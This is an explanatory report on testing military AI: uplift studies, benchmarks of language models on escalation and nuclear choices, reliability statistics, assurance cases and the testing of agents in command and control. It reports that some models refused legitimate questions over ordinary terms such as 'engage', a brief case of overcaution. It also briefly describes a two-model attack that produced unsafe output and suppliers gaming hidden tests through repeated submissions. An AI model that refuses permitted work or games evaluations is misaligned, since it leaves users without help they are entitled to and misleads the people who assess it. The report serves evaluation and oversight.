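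Over-reliance is hard to measure because a good system rarely gives wrong advice. In 100 cases, the 95% system gives wrong advice about five times. Testers can plant extra errors, but if they plant too many, the operators stop trusting the system and behave unlike real users. If each operator writes down an answer before seeing the advice, testers can count how many answers the advice changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. In a September 2026 call for proposals, DARPA cited research showing that users of decision aids sometimes abandon correct decisions for incorrect ones.

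Workload matters because a system that demands constant attention may fail on a long night shift. Testers usually measure it with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate six things, including mental demand and frustration, from 0 to 100, and the ratings are often averaged. Helmer and colleagues' session also mentioned eye tracking as an objective measure. Time to decide runs from when the information reaches the screen to when the operator acts. Testers need to report an error rate with it, because people can decide faster by thinking less.

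The main obstacle is the small number of human participants. Testers can run a model on a million clips overnight, but Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most systems. DARPA's call proposes a partial solution, a testbed that would place AI agents in a simulated market, compare their bids with well-studied patterns of human bidding, and use one agent to stand in for the human user. Testers could easily repeat this with every new model. However, Helmer and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet simulate people's part in such systems "in any validated manner". Until someone can, simulated users are better for finding problems worth testing on people than for measuring how often those problems affect people.

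### The mission, and a study of uplift

As with the air-defence missile, the measure of effectiveness might be the share of raids that leave the airfield open. To credit the AI with any of that, testers need to know what would have happened without it. Uplift is the difference:

uplift = result with the AI − result without it.

In a CSIS commentary, Jensen and Atalan suggest measuring decision time saved, errors avoided and mission reliability under uncertainty. They liken uplift studies to randomised trials in medicine. Uplift can be negative. In one study the commentary cites, software developers took longer with AI tools than without them, although those tools are now well out of date.

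For the drone-warning system, a study could run as follows.

1. Before the first session, write down the main outcome. Here it is the share of hostile drones that an operator correctly orders shot down before they cross the fence. Record mistaken shots as well, or an operator could score 100% by shooting at everything.
2. Recruit 40 operators from the units that would use the system, and give them all the same hours of training.
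3. Draw lots. Twenty operators get the AI's alerts. The other 20, the control group, use the same radar, camera and screen without them. A control group with older equipment would flatter the AI.
4. Give every operator the same 20 simulated raids, each with one hostile drone among other traffic, in random order. Let the AI give wrong advice in three of the 20, if earlier tests suggest that this is its usual rate.
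5. Have people who do not know which group an operator belongs to score the recordings.
6. Compute one score for each operator, then compare the two group averages.

Suppose the operators with AI average 78% and the control group averages 70%, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 points. The estimated uplift is eight points. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, and for two groups of size *n* with the same standard deviation *s* it is

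difference ± *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*),

where *t* is about 2.02 for groups of this size. The margin comes to 7.7 points, so the interval runs from 0.3 to 15.7. The system probably helps, but the benefit could be almost nothing or twice the estimate. Treating the 800 decisions as 800 separate pieces of evidence would give a much narrower interval and would be a mistake, because 20 decisions by one person share that person's skill and habits.

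The average can also conceal a weakness. Suppose the operators with AI stopped 85% of drones when its advice was right and 40% when it was wrong, while the control group stopped 70% of both sorts. If *q* is the share of raids with wrong advice, the AI helps only as long as

85(1 − *q*) + 40*q* > 70,

which means that *q* must stay below one third. In the study it was 15%. An enemy who found a way to fool the model in half of all raids would turn the uplift negative, at least until the operators learned to ignore it. For a commander, that threshold of one third may be more useful to know than the eight points.

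Evaluators cannot bring back forty operators for an uplift study every time a developer retrains the model. It would be sensible to repeat the model and system tests for each version and save uplift studies for large changes.

### Benchmarks for language models

Language models that advise staffs need measures at the same four levels, but many of their tasks have no right answer. One response is to measure what a model tends to recommend. CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests for AI, did this with 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*). Each scenario offers two or three options for what a state should do. The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to Claude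 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude chose force about 17% of the time and the smaller Llama about 45% when the only options were force and no force. The models generally recommended force more readily to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China or Russia. Their answers also depended on the options offered. Gemini looked aggressive in the two-option questions, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was a third option.

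A lower percentage is not necessarily better, because a model that always advised against force would have the lowest rate but would give bad advice to an invaded country. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark has no ground truth, so newer models cannot beat its results as they would a test score. Newer models have, however, made the results largely obsolete. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, added only DeepSeek V3, and suppliers have since replaced all eight models.

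Much the same team tested newer models on nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% they switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Testing each prompt only once would therefore have made a good deal of random variation look like a consistent tendency of the model.

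The findings have been unstable enough that a ministry that banned a model because of them in May 2026 would have had to reconsider by autumn. In May, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* described what appears to be an earlier version of this study, with seven models. It reported that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were more inclined than other models to advise states to acquire them. In the August paper, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers, and no two models differed significantly on acquiring nuclear weapons.

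The format of a test may also affect the results. *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a developing nuclear crisis, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. In the single-question benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate 58% of the time. The models and options differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to predict behaviour in a long crisis from answers to single questions.

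Questions about rules do have right answers. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions written from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Most of the models were old or small, yet the best scores already left little room for improvement. GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, scored 94.3%, or about six fewer correct answers than GPT-4o. ARMOR can therefore identify a weak model but can hardly rank strong ones. Picking the lawful option from a list of three is also easier than staying lawful while planning an attack, which small models often failed to do in WARBENCH.

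ARMOR measures the false refusal rate, which civilian tests usually leave out. This is the share of legitimate questions that a model declines to answer. It matters in defence because a model that refuses questions about weapons is of little use to a staff officer. Refusals were rare, but Johns and colleagues found that ordinary military terms such as "engage" appeared to trigger some of them.

MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis that the best model passed at 62%, is more recent and leaves more room. It covers 20 models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Besides counting requirements, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compute a weighted score:

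(weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) ÷ weight of all requirements.

Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance, and each wrong move loses 9 or 5 points. For example, if a brief's requirements are worth 30 points and it meets 19 points' worth but loses 5 for treating an unconfirmed report as fact, it scores 14 ÷ 30, or 0.47. Muse Spark 1.3 had the top score, 0.57. The models met 58% of requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, about three per brief, but came fifth for the share of requirements it met. A staff that worries more about errors than omissions might prefer it to the top-scoring model, but would need to see both the number of wrong moves and the share of requirements met to know that.

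GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company, and another improvement of that size could soon change the top of the table. With ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the order of neighbouring models means little.

### What can be standard, and what cannot

Definitions are the easiest part to standardise. Test procedures come next, and they can strongly affect scores. MA-Bench, a language-model benchmark, limits briefs to 3,000 words. Without that limit, the correlation between a model's score and the length of its brief rises from 0.26 to 0.70, so a buyer could end up choosing a model for writing longer briefs. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question and reporting how often the answers agree, shuffling the options, varying the countries, and counting refusals. For tests with people, a common procedure would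 require a control group and some wrong advice. Reports could then follow one format, with the model version, the conditions, the counts behind each percentage and a confidence interval.

A single pass mark is a different matter. Suppose an operator has to decide whether to shoot when the model raises an alarm. Call the cost of a mistaken shot *f* and the cost of a missed drone *m*. If the alarm is right with probability *p*, holding fire costs *pm* on average and shooting costs (1 − *p*)*f*. Shooting is the better choice when

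*p* > *f* ÷ (*f* + *m*).

The threshold is 10% at a remote base where a missed drone is nine times as bad as a wasted shot, and 90% beside a civilian airport where a mistaken shot may be nine times as bad as a missed drone. The model in the example has a precision of 82%. If real traffic had the same mix as the test clips, its alarms would justify a shot at the remote base but not beside the airport, so no single pass mark would be right for both. The law of war also sets limits that no weighing of harms can override. A standard can instead require each programme to write down its own pass mark, with reasons, before it sees the results.

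Countries will probably agree on much less than a full set of measures. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* calls for shared benchmarking frameworks within NATO. But Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher at the Seoul session, thought complete consensus was unrealistic and warned that countries may end up arguing about who wrote a standard instead of what is in it. Countries have less to argue about in definitions and report formats than in test content.

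### Training to the test

Once contracts depend on a score, suppliers will try to raise it. This is harmless if the test samples the whole operating envelope fairly, because training for the test then also prepares the model for the job. But it does harm when the model learns the particular test questions or some quirk of the test data, as happened with the networks that recognised the ground around a vehicle rather than the vehicle itself.

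The usual reply is to keep the test set hidden. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their foreign-policy questions so they could reuse them on later models. Secrecy is hard to keep when the model runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier receives every test question. A ministry can avoid this by running the model on machines it controls, through an evaluation harness. A harness is software that connects to any model, runs the tests and scores the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the Pentagon and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies asked industry in 2026 for a harness that works with any vendor's product and for benchmarks that the government defines.

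Repeated submissions can also make scores on a hidden test misleading, because a supplier can submit many versions of a model and keep the best score. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions, all truly 80% accurate, to a hidden test of 400 questions. Chance alone typically moves each score by about two points, and if the versions err independently, the best of them will score about 84% on average. Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it still wouldn't reflect a real improvement. Testers can limit the number of submissions, or keep a final set of questions that each supplier faces only once.

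Regularly replacing the test questions removes any that have leaked anyway, but scores from different years are then not directly comparable, because the new set may be harder. Testers can correct for this by running an unchanged reference model on both sets. If its score falls from 80% on the old set to 74% on the new one, the new questions are harder, and a new product that scores 78% may be better than one that scored 80% last year. Testers can then publish the retired questions for outsiders to examine.

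CSIS favours many competing benchmarks, an approach its commentary on foreign policy calls a marketplace of standards. Suppliers would find it harder to tune a model to a dozen tests than to one. But they could pick the test that suits them and advertise that result, unless the buyer chooses the tests and insists on seeing all the scores.

The closer a measure is to mission performance, rather than the performance of the model alone, the harder it is to game. A supplier can quite easily tune a detector to a collection of clips. It is much harder to raise the scores of 20 operators in raids they have never seen without giving them a product that helps, although a supplier with access to the simulator could still tune its product to the way the simulated drones fly.

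## How many trials does a claim about an AI system need?

A supplier might claim that its drone-warning system fails in fewer than 1% of trials. One trial is one hostile drone flying towards the base, and the system fails if the operator gets no alert in time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that a reliability claim should also include the period and operating conditions it covers, and that average benchmark accuracy does not measure reliability in this sense.

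### From a clean run to a claim

Let *p* be the true failure rate, which nobody knows. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the chances in the next, it gets through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim 95% confidence, testers need a clean run so long that a system with failure rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

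(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a small failure rate *p*, the number of trials needed is close to 3 ÷ *p*. A failure rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. For one failure in a billion, the target in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), testers would need 3 billion trials without a failure. The paper's alternative is to prove most cases safe by analysing the code and to sample only the rest. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of cases, 3 million trials in the remainder are enough. This could work for an ordinary software lock that stops a gun from firing outside its sector, but much less well for a neural network.

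By the same formula, 20 shots were too few to demonstrate a 90% hit rate for the imaginary air-defence missile. Even 20 hits would only have supported a rate above 86%, and the 18 hits it scored are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The crew would have needed 29 hits in a row to demonstrate 90%.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular system meets the claim, which also depends on how many bad systems suppliers send for testing. Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials is ten times better than the 1% claim requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

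Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test that tolerates one failure. They then add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a 1% claim, allowing one failure raises the number of trials from 299 to 473, and the good system then passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. Allowing two failures raises the number of trials to 628.

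### Why 299 is rarely enough

A test with no failures supports a claim only about cases like those tested. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), AI software turned written requirements into engineering models and eventually succeeded in all 604 cases. That puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for the same mixture of prompts and models.

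Suppose the drone-warning system has to work by day and night, in clear weather and fog, and with and without jamming. That makes eight combinations, and a 1% claim for each takes 8 × 299 = 2,392 trials. Because any of the eight claims could be wrong, testers who want to be 95% confident in all of them at once can divide the 5% risk of error by eight, a method called the Bonferroni correction. They then need 505 clean trials per combination, or 4,040 in total.

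*CORE-RL* (2026) tested simulated robots 10,000 times at each setting and passed a controller only if testers could be 90% confident that it failed in under 5% of runs. One car controller failed in 4.6% of runs but did not pass, because correcting for several settings raised the upper bound on its failure rate from about 4.9% to 5.1%. In another task, a controller failed in 3% of runs when noise disturbed its steering commands, but in 68% when noise also disturbed its sensors. A single bound for both settings would have hidden this difference.

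Rare targets also make testing harder, because each trial of a detection rate needs a real target. For the missile-launcher detector, 299 trials require 299 launchers. In the countryside, where one object in 1,000 was a launcher, testers would have to sample about 299,000 objects to find that many. They can park launchers there instead, but an enemy might choose different positions.

Independence often fails in practice. Suppose that 300 video clips come from only 30 drone flights, with ten clips per flight. If all the clips from a flight succeed or fail together, there are really 30 trials, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction:

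effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of clips per flight and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 clips are worth about 55 trials, and the bound is about 5%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A vehicle may enter a stretch of difficult conditions and stay there, or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. They also conclude that a long clean run can eventually reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor is initially 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. A system with that failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once in a million demands, so a million clean results would suggest that the tests were too easy or that the scoring missed failures.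 This does not apply to a system simple enough to be free of faults, but Salako and Zhao do not expect software that relies on machine learning to be fault-free.

An enemy makes random sampling even less informative. If a detector has a blind spot that covers one situation in 10,000, 299 random trials have only a 3% chance of finding it. An enemy who finds it can exploit it every time, so the failure rate in battle may be very different from the rate in the test. Looking for the blind spot with more random trials would be very expensive. Testers need a separate budget for deliberate search, and they can't use the number of failures it finds as a failure rate.

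### Getting more from fewer trials

**Designed experiments** vary several conditions at once, so each trial helps answer several questions. Suppose testers fly 40 trials in each of the eight combinations, 320 in all. They can compare the 160 day trials with the 160 night trials, then use the same 320 to compare clear weather with fog. Changing one condition at a time from a common starting point would take four groups of 160, or 640 trials, for the same precision.

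The design measures average effects well but is much weaker at ruling out rare failures, since 40 trials without a failure in one combination only put the failure rate there below about 7%. To claim more, testers have to assume that the combinations resemble one another or that the effects of darkness and fog add up. These assumptions may not hold for a learned model, so a designed experiment does not replace the search for blind spots. The Pentagon's AI guidebook, *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), notes that the automated tools for that search must run in an accredited simulation.

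**Combinatorial testing** economises on the conditions themselves. Four tests are enough to include every pair of settings in the example:

| Test | Light | Weather | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Normal |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Jammed |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Jammed |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Normal |

The saving grows with the number of conditions. For the 160 combinations in the ATRNet-STAR radar dataset, 20 tests can cover every pair of settings and 80 can cover every set of three. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures come from interactions between a few conditions. If the drone-warning system fails only when night, fog and jamming occur together, all four tests in the table will miss the failure.

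Coverage figures need care for two other reasons. According to *M$^3$-Test* (2026), the guarantee depends on how testers divide up the conditions. If they combined light and weather into a single four-setting condition, visibility, covering every pair would take all eight tests instead of four. "Full pairwise coverage" could therefore describe either plan. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) warns that such test sets are not representative, so their pass rates are misleading. Half of the four tests are in fog, for example, but few air bases have fog half the time. These tests are useful for finding failures but cannot replace the 299 trials needed to support a claim about the failure rate.

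In **sequential testing**, testers use the results so far to decide when to stop, which saves the most trials on bad systems. A system that fails in 5% of cases will show its first failure after about 20 trials on average. Testers who require 299 trials without a failure can stop there and send the system back, but a good system still has to complete all 299.

Changing the plan after seeing the results can make a test too lenient. Suppose a system fails once in its 299 trials, and the testers then continue to 473, the number required when one failure is allowed. Each plan is sound by itself, but combining them gives a system with a 1% failure rate two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses bounds that stay valid whenever testers decide to stop, but this requires a small multiple of the number of trials in a fixed plan.

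**Bayesian methods** count evidence from earlier tests. The Department of Defense's manual on AI testing tells operational testers to make the most of all relevant data, including contractors' tests, developmental tests and simulation results. In *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) tried several ways to do this with test data on Stryker armoured vehicles. In one, analysts choose a reduced weight for old data when the vehicle or its environment has changed. In another, they estimate the weight from the data, which requires fewer assumptions but much more computing. The researchers also calculated how many miles of driving testers could have avoided by stopping once they had sufficient evidence.

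Suppose an old version of the drone-warning system passed 299 trials, and the testers count each as half a trial of the new version. They then need only 149 new trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1%. The new trials alone would only show a rate below 2%, so the stronger claim depends on the choice of one half. If retraining has made the model worse in fog, counting the old fog trials makes the new version look more reliable than it is.

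The assessor's starting belief can matter even more. Salako and Zhao describe a conservative method in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor believes beforehand that the system probably fails at most once in 1,000 cases, and wants 95% confidence in the 1% claim. If the trials are independent, the number of clean trials depends heavily on how strong that belief is:

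| Confidence before testing | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |

A supplier would like the assessor to start at 90%, so a buyer should ask, preferably before the trials begin, who chose that figure and what evidence supports it.

### From one claim to a whole ministry

Suppose a ministry has 400 AI systems, updates each of them four times a year and demands 299 trials for every update. That comes to

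400 × 4 × 299 = 478,400 trials a year.

The number of systems is roughly the UK's. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Coaker (2025) put the total at "over 400 AI-related projects and programmes" in the UK Ministry of Defence. That total is uncertain. In *MOD AI projects list FOI* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, the ministry said it kept no single central list and had based an earlier estimate of 200 partly on a survey from 2019. The count also depends on what is defined as AI. Another minister, Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, counted only two AI contracts since July 2024 but added that many others contained some AI.

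Most of these projects do not appear to be weapons, and those that aren't need far less testing. The ministry released about 70 titles in its reply, including predictive maintenance for Chinook helicopters, a virtual agent for personnel administration, and software for managing the army's talent. Others, such as a digital academy, may have no system to test at all. The list also includes drones and a combat aircraft programme, and the ministry withheld some titles as operationally sensitive, so the full list may include a larger share of combat projects. On the other hand, the 2019 survey left out back-office projects.

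The simplest way to reduce the total is to sort systems by risk, which depends on how much harm a failure would do, how often the system runs and whether a person would catch the mistake. Suppose 240 of the 400 systems are low-risk and need a demonstrated failure rate below 10%, which takes 29 trials. Another 120 are medium-risk and need a demonstrated rate below 5%, which takes 59. The last 40 can contribute directly to someone's death and need a demonstrated rate below 1%. The total would then drop to 104,000 trials a year.

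That overstates the saving, because the 40 high-risk systems need separate evidence for each condition. With eight conditions and 299 trials in each, the total rises back to 438,880. Sorting then saves only 8% of the trials, but it moves most of them from office software to weapons, which is probably the better reason to do it. Wrong labels would undo this benefit. For example, a tool for summarising reports looks low-risk, but it is high-risk if someone uses its summaries to choose targets.

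Programmes save more by not repeating every test after every update. The Pentagon's manual requires them to set criteria for retesting fielded systems, track model and data versions, and automate testing as far as possible. Suppose one update in four retrains the whole model and triggers a full test. After each of the other three, a high-risk system repeats the full 299 trials in each of the two conditions the update was meant to change, and gets a 29-trial check in each of the other six. The low- and medium-risk systems need no new trials after those three updates, because only the software around the model has changed.

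| Rule | Trials a year |
|---|---|
| 299 trials for every update of every system | 478,400 |
| Sorted by risk, one claim per system | 104,000 |
| Sorted by risk, eight conditions for high-risk systems | 438,880 |
| The same, but mainly retesting what the update affects | 202,360 |

The short checks are the weak part of this plan. If an update raised the failure rate in fog to 5%, a 29-trial check would still find no failures 23% of the time. For models that work on stored data, testers can do better by running the old and new versions on the same large collection of images and examining only those where the two disagree. This lets them search 10,000 images for side effects without labelling them all. The manual lists a similar technique, differential testing, which uses disagreement between similar programs as a sign of a fault. Comparing versions cannot reveal mistakes that both make. It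 is also less useful for an autonomous aircraft, because one different turn changes everything the aircraft sees afterwards.

These totals also combine trials of very different cost, from tests on stored pictures to live flights. The 40 high-risk systems account for 188,320 of the trials in the last row. A range that managed 20 flights a day for 250 days a year could complete 5,000 a year, so running all of these trials as live flights would occupy about 38 ranges for a year. Fewer ranges would be needed if simulation could supply most of the trials.

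## Does a test result still hold once the system is in use?

If a detector passes its trials in March, the result shows how one version behaves on one set of images. The analysts who use it in June will have different images, perhaps from another season or satellite, and more trials in March would not tell them whether the result still applies. To judge that, they need an argument, which an assurance case sets out in writing so that other people can check it for flaws.

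### A case for the launcher detector

An assurance case for the missile-launcher detector could be as short as this, with made-up figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On daytime images of the border region from satellite A, version 4 finds at least 90% of launchers. |
| Evidence | Version 4 found 285 of 300 launchers (95%) in images its developers had never seen. Allowing for chance, that supports a rate of at least 92%. |
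| Argument | The test images came from the same satellite and region as the images in service, at the same angles. They showed the types of launcher the enemy owns, parked as the enemy parks them. The unit runs version 4 with the settings used in the test. |
| Conditions that void it | The supplier retrains the model, the satellite changes, the enemy adopts new camouflage, or more than 1 launcher in 16 is in snow. |

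The evidence can be faultless and the claim still false, because every sentence of the argument describes something that may change. The snow condition shows how testers can make such a limit precise. All 300 launchers in the test stood on bare ground. Suppose that a separate test puts the detection rate in snow at 60%. If *s* is the share of launchers in snow, the overall rate stays above 90% as long as

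92(1 − *s*) + 60*s* > 90,

which means that *s* must stay below 1/16. Starting from the measured 95% instead of the cautious 92% would give a looser limit of one in seven. An analyst can estimate the share from a weather map, which is much easier than measuring the detection rate in the field.

In engineering, a defeater is a possible reason to doubt a claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning and assumptions behind each defeater, including dismissed ones, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change.

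### What agents do to the argument

The detector's case involves few factors, and a careful tester can list them, but this is harder for agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues examined what each of 240 testing practices, drawn from 26 public documents, assumes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a document stated or directly implied it, which left eight assumptions in four groups.

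| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one. | Build its own sequences of actions, so that two similar-looking orders have very different effects. |
| | They know the inputs in advance. | Choose which sources to consult. |
| | The connected tools and platforms are fixed. | Gain tools and subordinate agents after certification. |
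| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process. | Let each step depend on the last, and carry memories from one run to the next. |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change. | Behave differently because of its memory, with the same version number. |
| | The objective stays fixed. | Reorder its priorities as the situation changes. |
| Composability | Parts behave the same way when joined as when tested alone. | Pass other agents free text that no tester has seen. |
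| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and step in. | Act too fast, or on too many tasks, for one person to follow. |

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions, and that this undermines the argument in the assurance case. Even if the claim is clear and the test data are sound, the data no longer show how the system will behave in the field.

In one command scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group, and decides which radar or sonar to query. If testers add jamming, the agent may switch to other sources, so the testers can't easily tell whether the jamming or the switch made the picture worse. The agent also keeps its picture from one watch to the next, passing on its own inferences along with what the sensors observed. If it guesses at two in the morning that a contact is a fishing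 boat, it may be treating that guess as fact by eight. The software hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a retest. Freezing the agent's memory would restore the system that testers certified, but the agent would lose the continuity between watches that the navy wanted.

In another scenario, a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents. Each returns work that is sound on its own, but the three assume different timings and positions for the same forces. The fault appears only when the planner combines their work. Staff officers might have noticed it while talking to one another, but those conversations no longer take place. Two staffs who give the planner the same problem may also get different plans, even if neither has made a mistake.

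These are imagined cases. Richard and colleagues interviewed a dozen specialists but ran no tests on agents, and they inferred the eight weaknesses largely from what agents are and what test methods require. They acknowledge that classified programmes and informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. Designers can also keep some of the test methods' assumptions valid by making an agent less flexible. An agent with a fixed list of tools and no memory between tasks is less useful but considerably easier to test. The table is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask about a particular agent than as a judgement of all agents.

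### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". They propose ten narrower claims that evidence might support as test methods mature.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a defined job and defined conditions. | Scenarios sampled from a written description, as in testing self-driving cars. | A battlefield is harder to describe than a road. |
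| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right. | Scores for each step, sometimes from another AI model. | The model's verdicts can change when testers reword its instructions. |
| Software checks dangerous actions before they happen. | Written rules that block forbidden commands. | A commander's goal is often too vague to turn into a rule. |
| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation. | Many runs of one task from the same starting point. | A steady average can hide large swings in particular cases. |
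| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified. | Logs, replays, and tests that alter one memory at a time. | Few systems record where each memory came from. |
| A correction reaches everything that relied on the error, in time. | Tracing every summary, copy and action that came from it. | Damage builds up before the last copy changes. |
| The assembled system is as good as tests of its parts suggest. | The same scenarios with the agents arranged differently. | There are too many arrangements to try them all. |
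| Testers can examine the messages between agents. | Distorting messages and measuring the effect. | Standard formats for handing over tasks are still emerging. |
| They can trace a failure to its origin. | Planting known faults and following them. | Checks at each handover miss content that is well formed but wrong. |
| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. | Monitoring how the agents coordinate over time. | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds. |

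An experiment that Richard and colleagues cite shows that the claim about assembled systems matters in practice. An attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

Blocking forbidden actions looks like the most practical of the ten. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows that a software gate can guarantee that an agent never takes a prohibited action, provided that every command goes through the gate and the gate has the right information. But a gate cannot make an agent take an action it has omitted, and most failures in MA-Bench were omissions.

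The ten claims cover only three of the four groups. Richard and colleagues did not assess supervisability because testing it means studying people, which the practices they reviewed do not cover. They also point out that judging whether an operator trusts an agent too much requires first measuring how well the agent performs. This is a large gap, since armed forces usually offer human oversight as a main safeguard. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to have agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised oversight as well as rigorous testing. An operator who approves nearly everything may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading its advice. Richard and colleagues suggest recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting some wrong advice, as in the uplift study, would also help distinguish the two cases.

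### Twenty steps at 99%

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to plan a fuel delivery and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the plan, the chance of a good plan is

0.99²⁰ = 0.82.

At 69 steps it drops below one half. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. With step accuracy *p*, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate *s* is about

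ln *s* ÷ ln *p*.

Small improvements in step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to about 138.

Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, and their errors are often related, so 82% is only a starting point:

| Assumption about errors | Chance that a 20-step plan succeeds |
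|---|---|
| Independent, 1% per step, never repaired | 82% |
| The same, but the agent repairs 19% of them in time | 85% |
| The same, but it repairs half | 90% |
| All in one task out of ten, at 10% per step | 91% |
| Error rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% during the task | 67% |

The 19% comes from *ReflectPO* (2026), which measured how often a small language model later recovered from its wrong steps. A stronger model may well do better. The row with all the errors in one task out of ten has the same average error rate as the first row and a better overall result. But an officer given one of those hard tasks gets a good plan only 12% of the time.

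Some evidence suggests that error rates rise during long runs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Later steps may simply have been harder, so experiments are more informative. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple running sum and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, but other factors still seem to reduce their accuracy. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) found that two reasoning models did worse on the same first steps when the whole task was twice as long. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause much of the drop.

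To check whether a test result will hold in use, testers can run the same task at two lengths and compare the steps both versions share. This is a better test than the usual graph of success against task length, which can't settle the question. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that a constant failure rate, like that of radioactive decay, might explain such graphs. But Zhao proves that, because some tasks are harder than others, graphs of the same shape can also fit a failure rate that rises during each task.

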